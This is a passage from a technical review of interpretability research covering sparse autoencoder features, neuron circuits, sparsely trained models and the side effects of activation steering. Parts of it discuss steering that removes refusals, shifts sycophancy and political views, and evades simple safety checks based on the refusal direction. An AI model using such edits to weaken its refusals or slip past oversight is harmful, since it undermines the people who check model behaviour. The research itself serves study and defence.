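A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily make such groups larger. On image classes and on sentences from one- to five-star reviews, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer features active together to identify a class than narrower ones with a similar number of active features per input. A larger dictionary therefore spreads a concept mainly by having different features activate on different examples of it.

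Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters and longer prefixes of tokens as concepts. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect the letter somewhere near the start. When they went from each concept to its feature and back, they returned to the same concept 0.3% of the time.

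Spelling is an unusual test, and features for topics may match better. The mismatched features were still meaningful, but they grouped tokens along different lines from those the researchers were testing. When one fairly specific feature contained most of another's tokens, the broader one was usually a sensible category, such as news media for Reuters and CNN.

### One entry in the dictionary, thousands of coordinates

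Even a feature that matches its concept perfectly is a single unit only in the autoencoder's dictionary. Clamping a feature from its current strength $f_i$ to a chosen value $c$ adds $(c - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation vector, and $d_i$ is usually nonzero in every coordinate. In Gemma 2 9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 coordinates, a direction of length one spread evenly over them would have entries of about 0.017 in size. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried values of $c$ from 100 to 575. With an evenly spread direction, clamping an inactive feature to 400 would move every coordinate by about 6.7. Later MLP neurons also respond unless their input weights are perpendicular to $d_i$. Editing one feature therefore changes the model much more broadly than an edit of the same size to one coordinate.

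### MLP neurons can be just as sparse

Fereidouni and colleagues' results don't show how features compare with MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis. In their study of verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues also tested SAEs with eight features for each coordinate of the vectors they reconstruct. The study used four sentence templates, some with other words between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the highest-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

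They call the chosen set of units a circuit, and evaluate it with two scores. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right verb form over the wrong one:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}$$

"Circuit only" means that every unit of the tested kind outside the circuit is set to its average value, and "none" means that all units of that kind are. Completeness is the same fraction, but with "everything except the circuit" replacing "circuit only". A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If other units could fully replace the circuit, completeness would stay near 1, so it also tests for redundancy.

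About 200 MLP neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect results on both scores. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. The circuits were about as sparse as those made of SAE features. Few neurons are therefore enough for this task, and the other MLP neurons can't replace much of what those few do.

Neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used coordinates of the MLP output as their units. Each neuron's column of $W_2$ usually has nonzero entries in all 4,096 of these coordinates, so each coordinate holds only a small part of the column. If an answer depends on a single neuron, preserving its contribution exactly takes one unit in a circuit of neurons but nearly all 4,096 in a circuit of output coordinates.

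The result also depended on how neurons were ranked. With integrated gradients, the most common method, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference by using RelP, which estimates each unit's effect in a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds quantities such as the attention weights fixed. They ran the final tests on the original model. In their experiments, RelP needed one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten.

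The task limits what the result shows. The paired sentences share almost everything except number, and the averages preserve much of what they share, so the 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, not everything the model needs to produce a verb. When the team ranked units without using the pairs, circuits of MLP neurons were still much smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but the sentences came from the same templates. Agreement is also a frequent rule with a definite answer, like the choice of a word after "an". A small circuit also doesn't have to consist of monosemantic units, because each of the 200 neurons may do other jobs on other text.

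The same paper also studies a question that takes two steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Llama has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found 257 influential neurons and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these 23 into six groups and changed each group's activations. For five of the groups, this changed the model's answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

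One neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, was particularly influential. Changing this neuron alone made the model name the state instead of its capital on more than half of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that single neurons can have large and sensible effects, but the team didn't measure what else this neuron affects.

### SAE steering against simple baselines

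Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that turning up an SAE feature was not an excellent way to steer a model toward the feature's concept, though it should be if each concept had its own feature. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, and compared the features with other ways of detecting the concepts and steering the model toward them.

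To grade steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any one of them is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. For detection, the table gives the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

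| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained both to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
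| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing features with labelled examples instead of their published labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Many dictionaries therefore contained a feature that tracked the concept, but choosing by label had selected a different one. Steering did not improve, and the linear probe was one of the worst methods for steering despite being one of the best for detection. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

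Later studies made up much of this shortfall by choosing features differently. Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output, which raised the score on Gemma 2 9B to around 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by a measure called Δ token confidence improved steering in all three models tested, with the largest relative gain in the smallest model.

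Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For each tag, they looked for the features whose activity best predicted it. They then removed rare tags and features with almost no effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6. Prompting was still better overall. The features included the concept almost as well as prompting did, so most of the gap was in fluency and following the instruction.

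Removing the test of a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference, so the better labels seem to account for most of the improvement. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which the dictionary had a well-matched feature, whereas LoRA was tested on all of AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Their result shows that a well-matched feature can steer well, but not how many concepts have one.

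### Training the model to be sparse

An SAE has to find features in a model that was not trained to keep concepts separate. An alternative is to build sparsity into the model itself. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers that keep only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 hidden-state coordinates at each token, in all but the last two layers. Single coordinates in these models respond to a narrower range of words than those in an ordinary model. There is no reconstruction error because there is no separate dictionary, and researchers can follow the same coordinate through training. One coordinate came to respond to the word "work" in nearly every layer.

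Adding a constant to a single coordinate changed what these models wrote about, but sometimes made the text worse. Raising the "work" coordinate after the prompt "Once upon a time" produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and its engine. Raising a coordinate for numbers produced little except number words.

Takahashi and colleagues describe the cost in accuracy for their largest model as "just a few points", but their own results are worse than that:

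| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| ARC-Easy, science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag, choosing the next sentence | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 25.4% | 27.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so the sparse model lost most of the ordinary model's ability on those tests. The constraint may hurt performance less if it is applied elsewhere. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limits the number of active neurons inside the MLP blocks, and reports highly monosemantic neurons. In these models, a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity.

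Researchers can also make a model's connections sparse. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In one of them, the researchers traced how the model closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One MLP neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the string. This circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model. When they delete the circuit's few connections instead, the model fails at the task because no other part takes over. The two neurons may still have other uses.

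For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler and the model less capable. Larger models can improve both capability and simplicity. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than leading models, inefficient to train, and still largely unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, training sparse models takes substantially more compute than usual, and it is hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

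## How much else changes when a model is steered?

Researchers found most of the side effects described so far by testing a few benchmarks or text classes they had picked in advance, so they would have missed changes elsewhere. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steering three open models toward one behaviour at a time and scoring every answer for 67 behaviours.

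### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

The behaviours range from empathy and humour to making minimal code changes and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The average difference in activations between the two gave the steering direction. They added a multiple of this direction to the residual stream at every token in one middle layer.

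A change in behaviour can only be seen where the behaviour might appear, and nobody would notice a loss of empathy in answers about sorting algorithms. The team therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, including vague requests ("Book me a flight."), broken code, angry customer messages and borderline harmful questions. For each of the 96 prompts, they tried five steering strengths, from a push against the behaviour to an equal push toward it, and generated four answers at each strength. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, rated every answer on every behaviour, almost always on a scale from 1 to 4.

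For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores of behaviour $j$ as the strength of steering toward behaviour $i$ increased. If $\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of that line, then

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_p \beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i\, M_{ij}$$

where $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths. The numbers $M_{ij}$ form the cross-effect matrix, in which row $i$ lists everything that steering toward behaviour $i$ changed. $\Delta_{ij}$ converts each entry into points on the judge's scale. Each matrix took about 128,000 answers.

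| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that responded reliably to steering | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Tested pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

The number of significant pairs depends on how small a change the experiment could detect, which was about 0.1 points. More prompts would probably have made more pairs significant. The number of large effects is more useful, and it is much lower. On average, steering a behaviour moved one or two others by more than half a point in the smallest model and about seven in each of the other two. These changes are measured from the strongest push against the behaviour to the strongest push toward it, so steering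 in one direction from the unsteered model should produce changes roughly half as large.

As a control, the team steered along random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, and scores moved by only about 0.007 points. So a large change to the activations is not enough on its own to cause the side effects. However, this control was small, and models are generally less sensitive to random directions than to meaningful ones. Steering toward an irrelevant concept, such as football, would be a stricter test of whether the side effects are specific to the behaviours being steered.

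The judge model's ratings are less reliable. A second model from a different family gave very similar ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's and judge's ratings met the team's own standard for agreement on only four. The two models' ratings could be similar because the models share a bias, such as rating any long answer as showing initiative.

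### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering that makes a model more elaborate tends to increase initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching together, and to reduce punchiness and the habit of answering only what the user asked. Each matrix contains about five independent patterns by one measure, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling, so an edit with 30 side effects has made fewer than 30 independent changes.

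Length alone doesn't explain this pattern, since differences in length account for at most 19% of the variation in side effects. The pattern also remains after correcting for how the judge usually scores longer answers. In answers the models wrote without steering, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance. Ong and colleagues conclude that steering itself makes the behaviours change together, although unsteered answers may not vary much in how elaborate they are.

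Some of the largest effects barely count as side effects, because the scoring rubrics overlap. In the smallest model, steering toward security hardening raised initiative by 0.92 points. The rubric for security hardening rewards unrequested protections and the rubric for initiative rewards unrequested suggestions, so an edit could hardly increase the first score without increasing the second.

Nearly half of the significant side effects come mostly from something other than elaboration. In the Gemma models, the safety behaviours are only weakly tied to elaboration, so controlling for it would still leave most of the change in safety. In Qwen, strictness in refusing requests is much more closely tied to elaboration.

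### Side effects in only one direction

In the simplest form of the overlap argument, steering toward A changes B in proportion to the dot product of their directions. The dot product is the same in either order, so steering toward B must have an effect of the same sign on A.

Steering toward one trait can increase a second trait even though steering toward the second decreases the first. Among pairs of traits where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When the prompts were repeatedly split into random halves, at least 95% of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

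Similarity between directions was a poor guide to the size of the effects too. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 1% to 19% of the variation in behaviours held out from the fit, depending on the model. The best of several refinements explained 23%, and no single refinement was best for every model. Researchers sometimes check that a steering vector is safe by confirming that it points away from the refusal direction. In these models, similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the actual effect on refusal. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline had found side effects proportional to cosine similarity, but only in ratings of single words, which is very different from changing how a model writes whole answers.

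These results count against the symmetric version of the overlap argument. They don't show that the behaviours use separate units. A model may detect a behaviour along a different direction from the one that produces it, just as the encoder and decoder of an SAE can disagree. Suppose steering pushes along

$$v_A = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_B = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

while later layers detect the two behaviours with

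$$r_A = (1,\ -1), \qquad r_B = (0.5,\ 1)$$

Both behaviours depend on the same two units. Each edit raises its own target, since $r_A \cdot v_A = 1$ and $r_B \cdot v_B = 1.1$. But steering toward A also raises B by 0.5 ($r_B \cdot v_A = 0.5$), and steering toward B lowers A by 0.2 ($r_A \cdot v_B = -0.2$).

The asymmetry could also come from the answers themselves, even if no unit served both behaviours. A thorough answer will usually mention what remains uncertain, whereas an answer full of doubts may have little room for anything else. The cross-effect matrix can't distinguish between the two explanations because it records changes in the text, not their cause.

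### What perplexity and exam questions miss

Researchers who check for side effects usually measure perplexity or accuracy on standard benchmarks. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reports both. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. These checks are good at catching a broken model. In the *Key Path Identification* experiments, MMLU scores collapsed under the rival methods' best settings when the edit applied to every token, and the model produced fragments of web addresses.

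Perplexity checks are much worse at catching a working model that has changed its behaviour than a broken one. Ong and colleagues limited the strength of each edit so that the perplexity of the steered answers, measured by the unsteered model, was at most 20% higher than normal. All the side effects in their matrices therefore occurred in text that had passed a perplexity check, except for three behaviours that they accidentally steered too hard in the smallest model.

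*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of side effect. The study used five steering methods on three models to remove refusals, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and tested the results on 18 datasets. It discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a small amount. Even so, social behaviours such as sycophancy, and normative judgments such as moral and political views, shifted by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5% in the other two models. Performance on reasoning questions shifted by less than 2% in every case, so testing only reasoning would have missed these larger shifts.

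The direction of the changes was also hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma 2 2B agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama agree more often with right-leaning ones, especially without the filter on next-token predictions. Total side effects often more than doubled without that filter, so it is worth using even though it doesn't catch every side effect. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but stress that their experiments don't establish it.

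There is another reason not to be reassured by a steady MMLU score. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 ways of controlling two Gemma 2 models and found that weak steering sometimes raised MMLU scores. Reversing the steering direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the concept being added. Their eleven measures of side effects also ranked the methods differently. In particular, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests had little or negative correlation with most of the other measures.

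### Adding up the side effects

How researchers combine many measurements can determine whether an edit looks clean. Yang and colleagues average the losses on their eleven measures, after putting them on a common scale, and count improvements as negative losses. Siu and colleagues instead use the root mean square of the changes,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\big(y'_d - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the first method reports no side effect and the second reports 10 points. The second is the better choice for judging whether an edit is targeted, and the only sensible one for something like political opinion, where neither direction counts as an improvement. Its weakness is that random noise can only increase it. Researchers who use it therefore need to know what it gives when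 they simply run the unsteered model twice.

Side effects grow with the strength of the edit, so they also have to be compared at the same level of success. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one of the strongest methods lowered the other scores by an average of 12% of their range at a strength that raised the presence of the chosen concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2. No method of activation steering both expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt and had smaller side effects. This conclusion held for over 99% of weightings of the eleven measures when the team drew them at random with equal probability, and for about 90% when they favoured weightings in which a few measures dominate.

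Some of these losses come from the task itself. The concepts are unrelated to the questions, so an answer that brings in a concept will often be less relevant, however precise the edit is.

Tests in a single language can understate the damage. Yang and colleagues built their edits from English examples and tested them on the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, with every score on a scale from 0 to 2.

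| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR (a learned edit in every layer) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (another network writes the vector) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
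| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

For the last two methods, the intended effect was almost unchanged in the other languages, but the side effects at least doubled. Testing only the intended effect would have missed this increase.

### Amplifying the neurons for one language

All of these studies steer mainly along directions. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, edited individual MLP neurons in six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. To find neurons specific to a few of 18 languages, they measured how often each neuron was active in each language, rescaled those frequencies to add up to 1, and calculated

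$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the neuron's share for language $k$. A neuron with 90% of its activity in French and 10% in Italian scores 0.33, while one that is equally active in all 18 languages scores 2.89. The team kept neurons from the lowest-scoring 1% that were also frequently active in some language. To amplify a language, they set its neurons to the highest average value they had reached in any sentence of that language.

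The edit made answers in the chosen language more likely, relative to the original language, in about 90% of cases. The score counts any increase, however small, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean strong control. Even with the English neurons set to zero, Indonesian prompts shifted toward English in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. At least for English, then, a high score doesn't show that amplification caused the shift.

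The side effects depended heavily on which questions the team asked. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the team amplified neurons for the question's language and when it amplified neurons for another language.

| Model | Factual knowledge, same language | Other language | Pronoun puzzles, same language | Other language | Cause and effect, same language | Other language |
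|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −7.2 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.3 | −6.7 | −0.4 | −5.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.9 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −5.5 | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.3 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −1.4 |

The edit's damage appears only on reasoning questions in a different language from the neurons. Testing Italian neurons only on Italian questions would therefore make the edit look harmless, as would testing every language with only factual questions, which are the closest equivalent of MMLU here.

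Some of this damage is the intended effect. An edit that pushes a model toward Italian should make it worse at answering questions in Turkish. But amplifying the English neurons consistently lowered accuracy on the pronoun puzzles, and Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that those neurons may also contribute to reasoning.

The neurons for related languages overlap, most strongly for Indonesian and Malay, but this overlap didn't reliably predict the effect of an edit. Amplifying the neurons for Indonesian or Malay didn't improve the model's predictions of text in the other language, whereas amplifying French neurons could improve its predictions of English text.

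The effect on the chosen language also depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't name the target language, Gemma 2 9B's English-to-French translations scored only 0.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Amplifying the French neurons raised this to 4.5. When the prompt specified French, the same edit lowered the score from 41.9 to 37.7, so an edit can help a model choose a language and still make it worse at using that language.

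### Screening SAE features before using them

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict, before steering, which of 300 SAE features in each of four models would cause fewer side effects. Duan added each feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at the last token of many short passages and measured two things.

Stability is how consistently a feature changes the model's output. Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the scores of all possible next tokens on passage $i$, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be the average change over $n$ passages. Then

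$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big|\cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\big)\big|$$

Collateral is the average number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of $\Delta\ell_i$. Without the division, a feature that does nothing would have the lowest collateral. The count includes changes that a researcher would want, such as changes to later basketball features when a basketball feature is turned up.

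For a small edit of strength $\alpha$, calculus gives an approximate change in later feature $j$:

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla u_j(h) \cdot d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of the steered feature, and $\nabla u_j(h)$ is the direction in which later feature $j$ is most sensitive. Steering a feature should therefore disturb many later features if its direction is close to many of these gradients. Calculating all the gradients would take a lot of computation, so Duan used substitutes that are easier to compute, such as how close the feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary and how strongly the feature directly affects the output scores.

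Crowding was the best single predictor of collateral in GPT-2 small, with a rank correlation of 0.47, as the overlap argument would suggest. In Pythia-70m and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was the size of the direct effect on the output. This complicates the choice of features for steering, because Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that features with strong effects on the output tend to steer best. In Pythia, the geometry of the dictionary hardly predicted collateral.

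Duan then combined the predictors into one model and applied it to features left out of its training. Duan compared the features with the best forecasts to those with the worst, using new text. An asterisk marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Model | Stability, best forecasts | Stability, worst forecasts | Collateral, best forecasts | Collateral, worst forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
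| GPT-2 small | 0.61 | 0.54* | 3.49 | 4.01* |
| Pythia-70m | 0.88 | 0.80* | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28* |

Screening clearly worked in GPT-2, although the result for collateral isn't significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama it cut collateral by about a quarter but left stability unchanged. With a dictionary four times as large, screening in Llama improved stability but not collateral. In Gemma the gain was tiny, and the features with the best forecasts were, if anything, less stable. Comparing the features with the best and worst forecasts also overstates the benefit, because a researcher without a forecast would choose more or less at random. In GPT-2, the gain in stability over random features was less than half the gain over the worst ones.

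Duan's edits were also weak, with a strength of 1 throughout the main experiments, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen set features to values in the hundreds. The approximation behind the predictors works best for small changes, and in GPT-2 the advantage in collateral changes had already faded at a strength of 2.

Duan's best predictors changed from model to model, but some of the interference seems to be shared. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) searched two small models for pairs of SAE features that seem unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. They found that this interference shifts the models' next-token predictions, and that patterns common to both small models also affect much larger models from other families. Such patterns would be unlikely to recur if interference came only from each model packing concepts together in its own arbitrary way. Different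 models may arrange concepts alike because they learn from similar text, or some of the pairs may be related in ways that people don't notice.

### Forecasting the side effects of a new edit

Few people who want to steer a model can afford to generate and score 128,000 answers first. Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict their matrix from at most about 2,000 answers that each model had written without steering. They trained a linear probe $r_j$ to detect each behaviour from the activations four or five layers after the edit. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts those later activations from the activations at the layer they planned to edit. The forecast for steering toward behaviour $i$ is

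$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

This formula uses one direction for steering and another for detection, so it can predict side effects with opposite signs, which similarity between steering directions can't do.

For the 10% of side effects that the formula predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50 to 58%. The abstract reports "substantially higher accuracy than simple baselines", but cosine similarity, tested in the same way, was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases. The formula's lead of 2 to 4 percentage points over cosine similarity is too small to distinguish from chance.

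The formula's main advantage is in ranking side effects. For a new steering direction, its ranking correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39 on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering direction. The formula's correlations are still far below the 0.83 to 0.91 that measurement noise would allow, and they exclude 21 to 30 of the 67 behaviours because the probes for those behaviours were too unreliable.

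The forecast misses most large side effects. The tenth of pairs it flagged contained only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of side effects. Out of 100 large side effects, it would catch about 20 and get the direction right for 18 or 19 of those. Flagging half of all pairs would catch 62 to 69, but the researcher would then have to test half of all pairs.

A simpler rule, which picks the behaviours that change easily whatever is steered, is better than the forecast at finding large side effects. Of the five behaviours it picked as most at risk from a new edit, two or three were among the most affected, compared with one or two for the forecast. But the rule requires earlier measurements of the side effects of other edits in the same model.

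Most of the error comes from the probes. Actually making each edit and applying the same probes to the resulting activations improved the rankings noticeably only in Gemma 3 12B. The probes learned to recognise behaviours in ordinary text, and steering may produce those behaviours in other ways. Better ways of detecting behaviours in a steered model would therefore help much more than better maps of how an edit travels through the layers.

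The forecast can also help in choosing between steering vectors. The length of $W v_i$ predicted fairly well which vectors would cause the most disturbance overall, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.79. Some of this correlation reflects the different strengths the team used for different vectors, and in the smallest model little may remain after adjusting for strength. A researcher with several candidate vectors could reasonably start with the one that has the lowest predicted disturbance and test the flagged behaviours first. But the forecast didn't flag four in five large side effects, so the other behaviours need testing too.
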